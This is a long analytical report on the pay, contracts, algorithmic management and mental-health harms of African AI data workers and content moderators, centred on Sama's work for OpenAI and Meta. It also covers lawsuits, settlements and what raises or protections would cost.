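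When work is standardised, the people who write the instructions decide which answers are correct, and a worker's differing answer counts as an error. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which quality analysts had more authority than moderators even when the moderators knew more about the subject. Elswah and colleagues found that moderators had little power to change policies even when they were the resident experts in a language. A worker can therefore have rare knowledge and still look easy to replace, which weakens any request for better pay.

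### Software as a supervisor

Managers can also use the same measurements to direct workers throughout the day. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign tasks, measure speed and accuracy, and help decide pay, suspension or dismissal. Typically, a moderator receives items one at a time from a queue. The software times each decision and compares a sample of them with a checker's answers. The resulting scores can lead to a warning, a bonus or dismissal.

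People usually remain involved in managing the work. Aapti Institute and GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026), which draws on more than 35 expert interviews and three consultations, describes one firm where staff assigned tasks by hand and another where a worker under strain could ask a supervisor for less work. Elsewhere, some workers had 50 seconds per task, some could not skip an item, and some had to let the company check their identity through the webcam. The moderators whom Elswah and colleagues interviewed had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves 29 to 41 seconds for each in eight hours without a break.

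Muldoon and colleagues saw such a system at Sama in April and May 2023, when they visited three of its centres in Kenya and Uganda and interviewed 46 workers and managers. Software recorded whether each person was "productive", "idle", "out of focus" (on another website), in training or in the bathroom. Workers who missed a daily target sometimes had to stay an extra hour without pay, and those who kept missing it might have to work five or six unpaid hours on Saturday. Sama arranged most of the interviews, which probably made people less willing to complain, but the researchers also spoke to workers they had found independently.

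Muldoon and colleagues report that by December 2023 Sama had stopped using screen-monitoring software, made 12-month contracts standard and introduced systems to prevent unpaid overtime. Their project, Fairwork, which rates companies' working conditions, raised Sama's score from 0 to 5 out of 10. Tighanimine and colleagues report that the score fell to 3 in the 2024/2025 evaluation.

AlgorithmWatch published a survey of Kenyan workers on 24 June 2026. It distributed a confidential questionnaire through encrypted Telegram and WhatsApp groups and approached some workers directly. The article does not give the number of respondents or any percentages, so its results are descriptions of practices and personal accounts. Workers said employers typically measured tasks per hour, accuracy, error rates, decision speed, idle time and attendance. The scores affected bonuses and contracts and could lead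 to discipline, and workers had little opportunity to appeal.

Aman, a moderator from Ethiopia's Tigray region, said that during the war there, the system sent him posts about the conflict in which hate speech and news reporting were hard to tell apart, and he had to decide immediately. His scores and bonuses suffered. The survey can't show how common such experiences are, and workers with grievances may have been more likely to reply. But the metrics they described closely resemble those that Muldoon and colleagues observed at Sama, so a few unhappy respondents are unlikely to have invented them.

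### Short contracts and the bench

A contractor that can train people in two weeks has less reason to keep them between projects. Sama's managers told Muldoon and colleagues in 2023 that most employees might be on yearly contracts, but most of the workers interviewed had one- or three-month contracts, and some had contracts of only a week. In 2026, CloudFactory was offering three- and six-month contracts for new projects, which WageIndicator presented as progress.

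When a project shrinks, workers may go "on the bench": they receive no pay but must stay available in case the contractor finds them another project. The term is also common in IT consulting, where people on the bench usually still draw a salary. Lilian, a former moderator who answered AlgorithmWatch's questions, was benched repeatedly for months at a time and struggled to pay for rent and food. Vivian, who had worked for the same company, never got a call back.

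Because demand is so uneven, workers are sometimes idle, and the bench leaves them with the cost. The client could instead pay a fee to keep a team ready, or the contractor could pay salaries between projects. The bench also gives the contractor a reserve of workers. Sama employed between 2,000 and 4,000 people in East Africa in 2023, and its managers told Muldoon and colleagues that at any time about 1,000 more were on the bench, 2,000 had completed the training and 40,000 had applied. Workers said they skipped lunch and worked extra hours to avoid being benched. Some also said managers benched pregnant women shortly before their due date to avoid paying for maternity leave.

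Platform workers also spend unpaid time looking for tasks and taking tests. The women in WageIndicator's small survey averaged 20 hours of unpaid work a month.

### Do the skills transfer?

Some of what data workers learn could help them in other jobs. Many of the workers Muldoon and colleagues interviewed valued the communication, office and computer skills they had gained at Sama, which also offered courses and help with CVs. Several others said their annotation skills were useful only to other annotation companies. Much of the work is applying one client's rules quickly in that client's software, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent workers from describing even that to a new employer.

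AlgorithmWatch's respondents were more pessimistic. One, an accounting graduate, had spent eight years in data work. Another kept many versions of a CV for different online tasks but said he effectively had "no CV". Respondents also mentioned non-compete clauses and the lack of recognised certificates.

The strongest evidence in favour of these jobs is a three-year randomised trial, cited by Muldoon and colleagues, in which people who received training and a job at Sama earned 40 per cent more on average than those who did not. The gain may come largely from Sama's own wages, so it doesn't show that other employers valued the skills. Sama's founder wrote in 2017 that employees often stayed little more than a year. By 2023, managers were aiming for three to four years, and employees were often staying for more than five. Workers said that outside jobs were scarce, which could explain the long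 stays even if their skills were useful. Sama had not surveyed its former employees for some time, so it had no recent figures on how many had found better work.

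## Pay, prices and what higher wages would cost

An AI company can pay a contractor several times what the contractor's worker earns for the same hour. The best-documented example is Sama's work for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022, because reporters obtained both the price OpenAI paid and the workers' payslips.

### One hour of work for OpenAI

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen people did the work in Kenya. Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of them. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax, depending on seniority and performance. Their take-home pay was about 11 to 16 per cent of the price. CBS News later saw documents showing the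 same price, but a former Sama employee told CBS that the workers earned $1.50 to $2 before tax.

A rough check suggests that the lower wage figure, $1.32 an hour, is plausible. The most junior labellers, called agents, had a basic salary of 21,000 shillings ($170) a month and a bonus of about $70 for working with explicit text. Over 21 nine-hour shifts, the total of $240 comes to $1.27 an hour, or $1.43 if an hour of each shift was a break. Tax would lower these amounts, and commission for speed and accuracy would raise them.

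Sama said that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid near the top of that range. Even on those figures, workers received 12 to 30 per cent of the $12.50 hourly price. Sama pointed out that the price also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of the quality analysts and team leaders who worked only on this project.

An agent's take-home pay is only part of what an hour of labelling costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a team had one analyst on $2 an hour for every three agents on $1.44, and one team leader on $3.74 for every ten agents, and that OpenAI paid only for the agents' hours. The team's combined take-home pay would be 1.44 + 2/3 + 3.74/10, or about $2.48, for each hour billed. If tax, insurance and pensions doubled that, about $7.50 of the hourly rate would still be left for the office, equipment, counsellors,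 sales staff, head office and profit. Sama has not published a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much of that was profit.

Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early, and OpenAI put the final value at about $150,000. At $12.50 an hour, that would pay for 12,000 hours of work, and the workers would have taken home between $16,000 and $24,000 of it. Sama moved most of them to projects without the $70 bonus, which had made up nearly 30 per cent of an agent's pay before commission. Others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers explained that they wanted to protect employees from such material, the team replied that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families".

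### The minimum wage and a living wage

Kenya has no universal minimum wage, but the legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time. That is more than an agent took home, although the receptionist's figure is before tax and the agent's is after tax. A legal minimum may also be less than people need. Sama says it follows the Anker method, which defines a living wage as enough pay for a standard working week to give a worker and their family a decent standard of living, including food, housing, schooling, health care and something for emergencies.

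After Perrigo's article, Sama told the news site Quartz that it paid 26,600 to 40,000 shillings ($210 to $323) a month, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Sama called this "well above the living wage", but its own staff had calculated a living wage of 27,469 shillings for 2022, according to Muldoon and colleagues, which is more than the bottom of that range. Sama also said that a comparable American wage would be $30 to $45 an hour. Prices in Kenya would have to be roughly 27 times lower than in the United States for the Kenyan salaries to buy as much as that, and the actual difference is far smaller.

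When Muldoon and colleagues visited Sama in 2023, they saw a payslip with a base salary of 23,805 shillings, and another worker said newcomers started on 20,000. A senior employee said the company liked to use the flexibility in the living wage calculation "to maybe pay a little bit below". A manager replied that everyone reached the living wage once bonuses and benefits were included. The worker with the payslip would have needed about $27 more a month to reach it on base pay alone. Giving 1,000 such workers that raise would have cost about $320,000 a year. By the end of 2023, Sama had agreed to pay everyone its living wage before bonuses.

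Fairwork (2025) followed up on such promises. This time Sama did not allow visits to its sites or a survey of all its staff, so the researchers recruited 32 current and recent workers through unions, other contacts and a public call. They confirmed that Sama paid reliably, on time and above the legal minimum. But workers said that compulsory meetings, corrections and wellness sessions could fall outside their paid hours. Sama then changed its overtime policy to count all three as working time, and Fairwork gave it the point for paying the minimum wage.

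Fairwork did not give Sama the point for a living wage. In August 2025 Sama had raised its lowest salary in Kenya from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings a month, or about $238, which is about $1.22 an hour for a 45-hour week. Fairwork found that Sama's calculation left out the cost of feeding a worker's dependants, although food is usually the largest expense in a poor household. Workers described living "hand to mouth" and borrowing to get by.

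Judging by the Ugandan figures, a living wage can easily go out of date. Before the August 2025 increase, Sama's lowest salaries in Gulu and Kampala were exactly the living wages it had calculated for 2022. The increase raised them by 4 to 5 per cent, whereas Sama's estimate of the living wage in Kenya had risen by 14.3 per cent in 2022 alone.

### What Kenyan data workers earned in 2026

WageIndicator, a foundation that collects pay data, ran its survey with Kenya's Data Labelers Association during the layoffs at Sama. In the month before the survey, female respondents earned an average of 21,850 shillings (about $169) from their main platform or contractor, and male respondents earned 26,107 shillings (about $202). No minimum wage legally covers their work, but 94 per cent of the women and 72 per cent of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs.

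Women earned less per month than men but reached the minimum wage more often, probably because WageIndicator adjusted the minimum-wage comparison for working hours but not the monthly averages. Some men reported as many as 229 paid hours in the month. Men may therefore have earned more mainly by working longer, so the monthly gap isn't evidence that women earned less per hour.

WageIndicator also compared earnings with its Living Tariff, a living wage for self-employed people that includes costs an employer would otherwise pay, such as insurance, internet access and electricity. Only two in ten men reached it, some by working extremely long hours, and none of the women did. Ephantus Kanyugi, now the association's vice-president, said one member had three jobs and still earned less than $300 a month. He had also seen a platform offering 30 cents for 1,000 tasks.

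These results are preliminary and come from only 57 people, who chose to take part. If about half were men, one man's answer changes the men's percentages by more than three points. The layoffs may also have made people with complaints more likely to reply. The averages leave out second jobs, so some respondents' total income was higher. The survey shows how someone can earn the minimum wage and still earn too little to live on, but its percentages can't be generalised to all of Kenya's data workers.

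### Pay for all the hours

An hourly rate can be misleading when people spend much of their time waiting for tasks or taking unpaid tests. Effective hourly pay corrects for this:

effective hourly pay = earnings / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

Women in WageIndicator's survey earned an average of $169 a month and worked an average of 20 unpaid hours. A woman with those averages and 160 paid hours would earn $1.06 per paid hour but only 94 cents per hour worked, which is 11 per cent less. At Sama in 2023, a worker who put in 45 paid hours and then five unpaid hours on Saturday would have earned a tenth less per hour worked.

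Unpaid waiting also lowers data workers' pay in rich countries. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the American campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. About a quarter spent more than eight hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 per cent of respondents were paid for such time. Someone on the median pay and hours who also waited eight hours without pay would earn $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour, which is 22 per cent below the stated rate.

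A self-employed worker should also subtract the cost of equipment, electricity and internet access before dividing. A contractor's employee normally doesn't have these costs, so the same effective pay is worth more to the employee.

### What specialists are offered

Specialists can earn far more. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The job board AITraining.jobs compiles *The AI Training Rate Card* from platforms' advertisements, and on 4 December it covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. Among roles open to people in the United States, the median was $90 an hour for mathematics and science, and the same for red teaming.

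Rates vary widely even within one kind of work. For law, medicine and finance, the median advertised rate for roles open to US residents was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. When the job board included roles in other countries, the lowest median was $12, at Welo Data. The job board attributes part of that difference to where the companies hire. Qualifications also differ within such a broad category, so the gap doesn't show how much pay differs for the same task.

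Workers also can't tell from an advertised rate how long the work will last. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") describes Katya, a writer who lost her job to automation. She found Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train AI, through an advertisement promising at least $45 an hour. She later joined a project there and liked the work and the pay, but Mercor paused the project after two days and cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat.

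Few people can do the work that earns lawyers high rates, so those rates don't show that a Kenyan labeller could earn the same. The American survey is a closer comparison because many of its respondents also rated and checked data. The respondents' median pay of $15 an hour was about 12 times Sama's lowest Kenyan salary. Living costs are also much higher in the United States, and a quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance.

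### What a raise would cost

The direct cost of a raise is easy to calculate. If 1,000 people work 2,000 hours a year each, paying them $2 more an hour costs:

$2 × 1,000 × 2,000 = $4 million a year

An extra $2 an hour would have at least doubled take-home pay for workers on the OpenAI project. For a client with revenue of $10 billion a year, $4 million is 0.04 per cent of revenue. It is about 0.4 per cent of the nearly $1 billion a year that Handshake AI, the specialist recruiter, takes in from AI training. On the OpenAI contract, paying $2 more for each of the 12,000 hours would have cost $24,000. In January 2023, about ten months after Sama delivered the last of the work, OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion.

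The same raise looks much bigger to a contractor. If it bills $12.50 an hour for those 1,000 workers, its revenue from them is $25 million a year, and the raise would take 16 per cent of that. Many companies have profit margins smaller than 16 per cent, so the contractor would probably have to ask the client for $14.50 an hour, or somewhat more if tax and pension contributions rise with wages. The client could compare that with other contractors' prices.

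The total also depends on how many people get the raise. It would be $400 million a year for 100,000 full-time workers and $4 billion for a million. Without a reliable count of data workers, no one can say what an industry-wide raise would cost. Revenue is also not the same as profit, and a small company that labels photographs of crops can afford less than a large AI developer. But cost is not a convincing reason for a large client to refuse a raise to the workers on one contract.

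### Are the jobs better than the alternatives?

Impact sourcing is outsourcing presented as a way to reduce poverty by hiring disadvantaged people. Sama's founder, Leila Janah, helped develop the idea in the late 2000s. The BBC's *Why Big Tech pays poor Kenyans to teach self-driving cars* reports that the company, then called Samasource, looked for people earning about $2 a day or less from odd or dangerous jobs and paid them around $9 a day.

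Whether such a job makes people better off depends on what they would have earned without it. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, measured this in the randomised trial mentioned earlier, which they ran in partnership with Sama. They assigned 1,115 young applicants who had passed an initial screening to three groups. A control group of 281 got neither training nor a referral, 286 got the ten-day training course but could not apply for a job at Sama, and 548 got the course and a referral to Sama, which still chose whom to hire. About half of this last group worked there at some point.

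The researchers interviewed people by phone at the start, after about 16 months and after about two and a half years. At the last interview, people in the control group earned an average of 13,440 shillings a month and worked 27 hours a week, and 30 per cent of them were unemployed. The other groups compared with them as follows:

| | Training only | Training and referral |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings | 15% higher, but could be chance | 37% higher |
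| Unemployment | 1 point lower, but could be chance | 10 points lower |
| Weekly hours | 0.7 more, but could be chance | 6 more (22%) |

This is good evidence that access to a Sama job raised people's incomes. The gain was 60 per cent for women and 26 per cent for men. People in the referral group also had more savings and were more satisfied with their lives. About a fifth of the final interviews took place after Covid restrictions began, when Sama's staff could work from home and many others lost income. The effect on earnings was similar when those interviews were excluded.

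Much of the gain came from having more work. Earnings rose by 37 per cent and hours by 22 per cent, so average earnings per hour were only about 12 per cent higher, though this figure is rough because the averages include people without a job. After 16 months, people who had only taken the training course were, if anything, slightly worse off than the control group, possibly because they were waiting for digital jobs they couldn't get.

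The trial also gives some reason to think that experience at Sama was useful elsewhere. Within the referral group, people who had worked at Sama and left earned about 8,300 shillings a month more at the last interview than those who had never worked there. But this comparison was not randomised, and Sama may have hired the more capable applicants, who would have earned more anyway.

Muldoon and colleagues heard less favourable accounts of the same employer in interviews in 2023. These included loans, unpaid overtime, fear of losing contracts, and managers who demanded sex in return for jobs. They also heard from workers whose wages had paid for education or lifted their families out of debt, and workers who had been at other contractors said Sama was among the better ones. Interviews can't establish how common each experience was or what the workers would otherwise have earned. The trial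 compared earnings, hours and life satisfaction, so it could find a large benefit even if people were working unpaid overtime.

The two studies are therefore compatible, because a job can be much better than unemployment and still pay less than the employer or its client could afford. Atkin and colleagues compared Sama's workers with similar people who had not been offered the job, while Muldoon and colleagues compared the workers' pay with a living wage and with what others gained from the work. Sama, which began as a non-profit, had become a for-profit company and raised nearly $85 million from investors. By Glassdoor's estimate, its directors in North America earned more than $300,000 a year, about 125 times an associate's salary.

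The case for impact sourcing also depends on whom the contractor hires. Sama reported in early 2023 that 70 per cent of its impact-sourcing recruits in Nairobi had lived on less than $1.90 a day. In Gulu, however, a supervisor said Sama now hired only graduates for entry-level jobs, and almost everyone the researchers interviewed there had a degree. Graduates may have had better alternatives than the applicants in the trial, and so may gain less from the job. IGC's *Matching digital service export jobs in Kenya* describes a second randomised study, which covers a wider range of employers. The study randomly varies which applicants appear on the shortlists that a recruitment agency sends to firms, and will track the applicants' earnings, skills and later jobs.

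### Would much higher pay distort the local economy?

Janah told the BBC that it was critical not to pay wages "that would distort local labour markets". If Sama paid substantially more, she said, housing and food could become more expensive where its workers lived.

Raising these workers' pay is unlikely to have a large effect on local prices. Sama had about 3,000 workers in Kenya when Fairwork assessed it. Paying each of them $2 more an hour would add $12 million a year to incomes in Nairobi, or less than $3 for each of the city's more than four million residents. The effect could be greater in Gulu, where Sama is one of the largest formal employers. But even if all of its roughly 300 Ugandan workers lived there, the raise would add only about $6 a year per resident in a city of about 200,000. Rents might still rise on a few streets near an office.

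Higher pay might also attract teachers or nurses whom the area needs more than it needs labellers. It would attract more graduates, who might push out the poorer applicants that impact sourcing is meant to help. Dishonest managers could also demand larger bribes for better-paid jobs. These risks are stronger reasons to supervise hiring and keep places for disadvantaged applicants than to hold down everyone's pay, especially as Sama's managers said they already paid 10 to 15 per cent more than other contractors and still had about 40,000 applicants on file.

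Janah was also talking about paying substantially more, so her argument is a weak reason not to pay the extra $27 a month that would have brought the worker with the payslip up to Sama's own living wage. Competition between contractors probably does more to keep wages down, since a small difference in price can lead a client to move the work to another country.

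## Injury from disturbing material and who bears its cost

Some people who review violent or sexual material for work develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), depression or anxiety, and their symptoms can continue long after the job ends. Someone with PTSD has intrusive memories of a traumatic event, avoids reminders of it and is often on edge. Sama paid workers a monthly bonus for labelling explicit text, but the bonus did not help anyone who needed treatment a year later.

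### How looking at a screen can cause PTSD

DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, normally rules out PTSD from things a person has seen only on television, in films or in pictures, unless the exposure was repeated or extreme and happened at work. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) explain in *I've Seen Enough* that people learn to fear a danger by watching it hurt others. This can help someone who sees a serious crash at a badly designed junction to avoid that junction afterwards. But a moderator may see many such scenes in a week, and something ordinary can later bring back the memory of one. Still, only about 4 per cent of people exposed to potentially traumatic events develop PTSD, according to research that Gauthier and colleagues cite.

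The way the work is organised can add to the risk. Odongo (2026), in *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, examined Kenyan court records in which former Sama moderators described a limit of 70 seconds per item, later cut to 50. Software usually chooses the next item, so someone who has just watched a killing can't ask for something milder. According to OSHwiki, the EU workplace safety agency's online encyclopedia, such software can also give some people much more of the worst material than others, with too little time to recover in between.

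Confidentiality makes it harder to get help. Sama's moderators typically could not discuss their work with family or friends, and according to Odongo, many signed agreements that kept them from telling a therapist what had caused their symptoms. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed 166 moderators at international contractors and found more severe depression among those who had talked about the job with fewer people. The same was true of PTSD symptoms among those who had experienced trauma. But ill people tend to withdraw, so the illness may have caused some of the silence.

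### Moderating posts and labelling for AI filters

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) spoke to about 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries and reported that much of what moderators see is mundane. Moderators can also often decide as soon as a violation is clear. People who label examples for an AI filter, however, may get material selected because it is disturbing, and may have to study it closely. Other kinds of labelling can be just as grim. Ephantus Kanyugi told AFP (2025) that labellers of crime-scene images had to zoom in on dead people's wounds to outline them, and got no mental health support.

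The workers who labelled text for OpenAI had to read each passage carefully enough to tell one kind of abuse from another, though they saw no pictures. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. Red teamers, by contrast, have to elicit the disturbing material themselves, as *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes.

Most of the research is about moderators, so nobody knows whether labelling harmful text injures people as often as moderating video does. Protection should be easier to plan for labelling, though, because a company building a filter collects its examples beforehand and can decide how many each worker will see, while a social network can't control what its users upload.

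### The medical reports from Kenya

Dr Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, examined more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts at Sama. Their lawyers filed his reports in court on 4 December 2024, according to *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024). The reports support a lawsuit by 185 former moderators against Meta and Sama.

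Kanyanya diagnosed PTSD, generalised anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder. Of the people he examined, 81 per cent had severe or extremely severe PTSD, and their symptoms had lasted at least a year after they left the job. At least 40 of the moderators in the case were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines such as sleeping pills. Four had developed a fear of clusters of small holes after seeing holes in decomposing bodies. According to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, the moderators told Kanyanya they had reviewed graphic content for eight hours a day, and sometimes ten. He concluded that this work was the main cause of their illness.

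These reports are strong evidence that many of the litigants were seriously ill. If Kanyanya examined 140 of the 185, about 113 had severe PTSD, which is 61 per cent of the whole group even if all the others were healthy.

The reports can't show how common PTSD is among all moderators, because people who are ill have more reason to sue. They also can't separate the effect of the content from everything else that had happened to these people. All of them had lost their jobs and were in a dispute with their former employer, and some were migrants who said Sama had housed them in dormitories with strangers. It would have helped to compare them with Sama employees who labelled street images and had also lost their jobs, or to have examinations from before the moderators started.

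A court, however, has to decide about particular people, and it can learn more about them from a psychiatric examination than from a survey of the industry. If a former moderator has flashbacks of one particular video from the queue, their content is evidence that they came from the work. Kanyanya gave evidence for the moderators, and Meta and Sama can ask other psychiatrists to challenge it.

### What studies of other moderators found

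For *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), researchers for the labour-rights organisation Equidem interviewed 113 moderators and labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines between August and October 2024. They included 42 people at contractors working for Meta, 24 for ByteDance and 17 for OpenAI, according to Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*. Interviewees described insomnia, hair loss, panic, suicidal thoughts and dependence on drugs or alcohol. One had lost 15 kilos in six to eight months. Among 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya, Equidem counted 60 incidents of psychological harm, according to Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*. One person can report several incidents, so the number of people affected may be lower than 60. Workers for different clients and in different countries described similar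 harm, but the interviews can't establish how often it occurs.

Gauthier and colleagues come closer to measuring that. Their 166 moderators answered questionnaires and worked mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 26 per cent scored above the threshold for probable PTSD, and 48 per cent above the one for depression. In the Seattle area, the researchers also gave clinical interviews to 19 moderators and to 26 data labellers and technical support workers who did not expect to see distressing material:

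| | Moderators (19) | Labellers and support workers (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26% | 15% |
| PTSD, by interview | 1 person | Nobody |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 3 people | Nobody |
| Major depression at some time in the past, by interview | 11 people | 7 people |
| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 2 people | 10 people |

Five moderators probably had PTSD according to the questionnaire, but the interviewers diagnosed only one. Survey figures may therefore be too high, though with one case among only 19 people, the true rate could be anything up to about 26 per cent. In the interviews, the moderators still had more symptoms of PTSD on average than the comparison group. Nobody examined the moderators before they took the job, so some of their past depression may have begun earlier.

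These Americans also had much better conditions than the Kenyan litigants. They spent an average of 4.7 hours a day on potentially distressing material, about half as long as the Kenyans reported, and 58 per cent of them earned at least $90,000 a year.

People who are suffering may be more likely to answer a survey about mental health. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, largely avoided this problem by getting answers from 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international entertainment company. They found moderate to severe psychological distress in 24 per cent of them, compared with 17 per cent in a study of students that they cite. Many of these moderators rarely saw anything distressing, and half of those who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. Moderation evidently doesn't injure everyone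 who does it, and the Kenyan group, who spent long hours viewing graphic content, was probably at the severe end.

### Paying for the illness after the job ends

Each of the moderators in Odongo's court records had medical cover of around 50,000 shillings (about $387), or less than two and a half months of their reported pay. An employer's cover normally ends with the job. A former moderator who is still ill must then pay for treatment, find free care or go without, and may be unable to hold another job. Some of the Kenyan moderators said their marriages had broken down. When Sama laid off more than 1,100 people in 2026, Equidem's *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns* called on Meta and Sama to provide severance pay and sustained support.

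A client could include this cost in the price of the work. Suppose that a quarter of moderators fall ill after a year of 2,000 hours, that each needs $2,000 of treatment, and that each loses a year's pay at Sama's lowest 2025 salary, about $2,860. The average cost per hour of moderation is then:

0.25 × ($2,000 + $2,860) / 2,000 = $0.61

That is about 5 per cent of the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower. Whatever the amount, workers and their families bear the cost if neither company sets the money aside.

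The law can shift some of the cost off injured moderators. A Spanish court recognised one moderator's trauma as a work-related injury, according to Altiorem, and such a ruling can help a worker claim work-injury benefits. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024), by doctors at a Barcelona hospital, describes a case of PTSD from moderation. Self-employed moderators are less likely to get work-injury benefits. OSHwiki notes that EU safety law generally doesn't apply to them, though a 2026 International Labour Organization treaty includes safety duties for platform work.

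### The American settlement

In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators in the United States, Alabama Public Radio (2020) reported. Selena Scola had started the case in 2018, saying that nine months of the work had given her PTSD. The settlement covered 11,250 people, according to Gizmodo. They had moderated Facebook in California, Arizona, Texas or Florida between September 2015 and August 2020, many of them for contractors. The settlement paid nothing to people who moderated Facebook from Nairobi in early 2020.

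| | Moderators in the American settlement | Former Sama moderators in Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Payment without a diagnosis | $1,000 | None from the lawsuit by September 2026 |
| Payment with a diagnosis | More, up to a maximum of $50,000 | Claim of 50 million shillings (about $387,000) each for mental distress, still undecided |
| Changes at work | Counselling and safer review tools at Facebook's US contractors | None under the settlement |

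Payments of up to $50,000 depended on how much money was left after screening and treatment, according to PR Newswire's *Facebook To Pay $52 Million To Class Of Content Moderators*. After everyone had received $1,000, at most $40.75 million remained before legal fees, enough to pay the full $50,000 to only 815 people, or 7 per cent of the group. Claimants also had to submit a doctor's diagnosis by March 2022, Top Class Actions reported, so anyone who became ill after that could not claim.

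The Kenyans could in theory get far more than the Americans, but only if a court grants their claim or the companies settle. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation almost two years after the moderators' lawyers filed the medical reports.

### Does counselling help?

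In replies published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), Meta says it requires its contractors to provide round-the-clock on-site support from trained practitioners, and OpenAI says it investigated Equidem's claims and found no evidence for them. Some workers Equidem interviewed said supervisors threatened people who took more than an hour and a half of wellbeing breaks a week. Meta's statement and the workers' accounts could both be true of the same office, since on-site counselling is little use to someone who can't take a break to attend it.

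The evidence on counselling is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who used their employer's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but were not clearly less distressed overall. Workers who worried about confidentiality were more distressed. Employers could address that worry by keeping counsellors' records away from managers.

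The contractor TaskUs studied its own resilience programme, which moderators attend during paid hours. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), who all work for TaskUs, followed 311 new moderators in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*. Secondary traumatic stress stayed at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50, while burnout rose by about one point. But only 131 people had results from the last stage, after 11 to 16 months, and some of the others may have left because they were unwell. The researchers argued that it would be unethical to deny anyone the programme for the sake of a control group, and suggested comparing different versions of it instead.

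### Blurred images and shorter exposure

Facebook lets moderators blur pictures or turn them grey. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) tested both methods. They randomly assigned 309 people to review the same 32 images in colour, in grey or blurred. Neither change made a measurable difference to people's mood, their anxiety or how often the images came back to mind while they read something else. Letting 365 other people choose the format didn't help either.

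Few of these participants had worked as moderators, and viewing 32 images in half an hour is very different from doing the job for months. Lewitzka and colleagues also describe an earlier study of professional moderators, in which viewing images in grey for two weeks improved positive mood, but viewing blurred images for the same period worsened it. Clients can reasonably offer these tools, but they have little basis for relying on them.

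The evidence for exposure limits is stronger. On Spence and DeMarco's 40-point scale, people who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points worse than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Seeing it even less often made almost no further difference.

This pattern matters because rotating staff doesn't reduce the total amount of disturbing material. If harm rose in proportion to exposure, halving each person's hours and doubling the number of people would leave the total harm unchanged. Rotation reduces total harm only if heavy exposure is disproportionately harmful. These figures suggest that it is, but they don't prove it, since people who are already distressed may find more of the content distressing. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear effect of daily hours, but most of their moderators spent about four hours or less a day on such material, so the study provides little evidence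 about an eight-hour day.

UNI Global Union's *Tech Workers Rising* demands eight protections, listing strict time limits first. If moderators could spend only four hours of a shift on disturbing material, the contractor would have to train about twice as many people for that queue. Its wage bill need not double, because moderators could do harmless tasks for the rest of the shift. Paid counselling time also lowers the contractor's income if the client pays per item. A contractor that protects its staff properly will therefore probably have to charge more than one that doesn't.

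## Where labour protection stops at borders and contracts

A contractor that limits its moderators' exposure to violent material can lose business to a cheaper one that doesn't, unless the law requires both to limit it. Most countries have laws that could help data workers, such as limits on dismissal, compensation for work injuries and a right to bargain collectively. These laws often fail to protect them because a platform treats them as self-employed, the client isn't their employer, the client is in another country, or nobody enforces the rules.

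Fixing only one of these gaps leaves many workers out. A law that made platform workers employees would not have helped Sama's moderators, who were employees already. Tubaro notes that researchers first saw misclassification as the main problem in data work but later found this view too narrow, since conditions are also bleak at conventional contractors.

### When a platform treats its workers as self-employed

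Minimum wages, paid leave and similar protections are mostly for employees. A self-employed plumber who sets prices and chooses customers doesn't get them. Misclassification means treating workers as self-employed when the facts of their work make them employees. A court can reclassify a worker, but someone has to bring the case, and the test for who counts as an employee differs from place to place.

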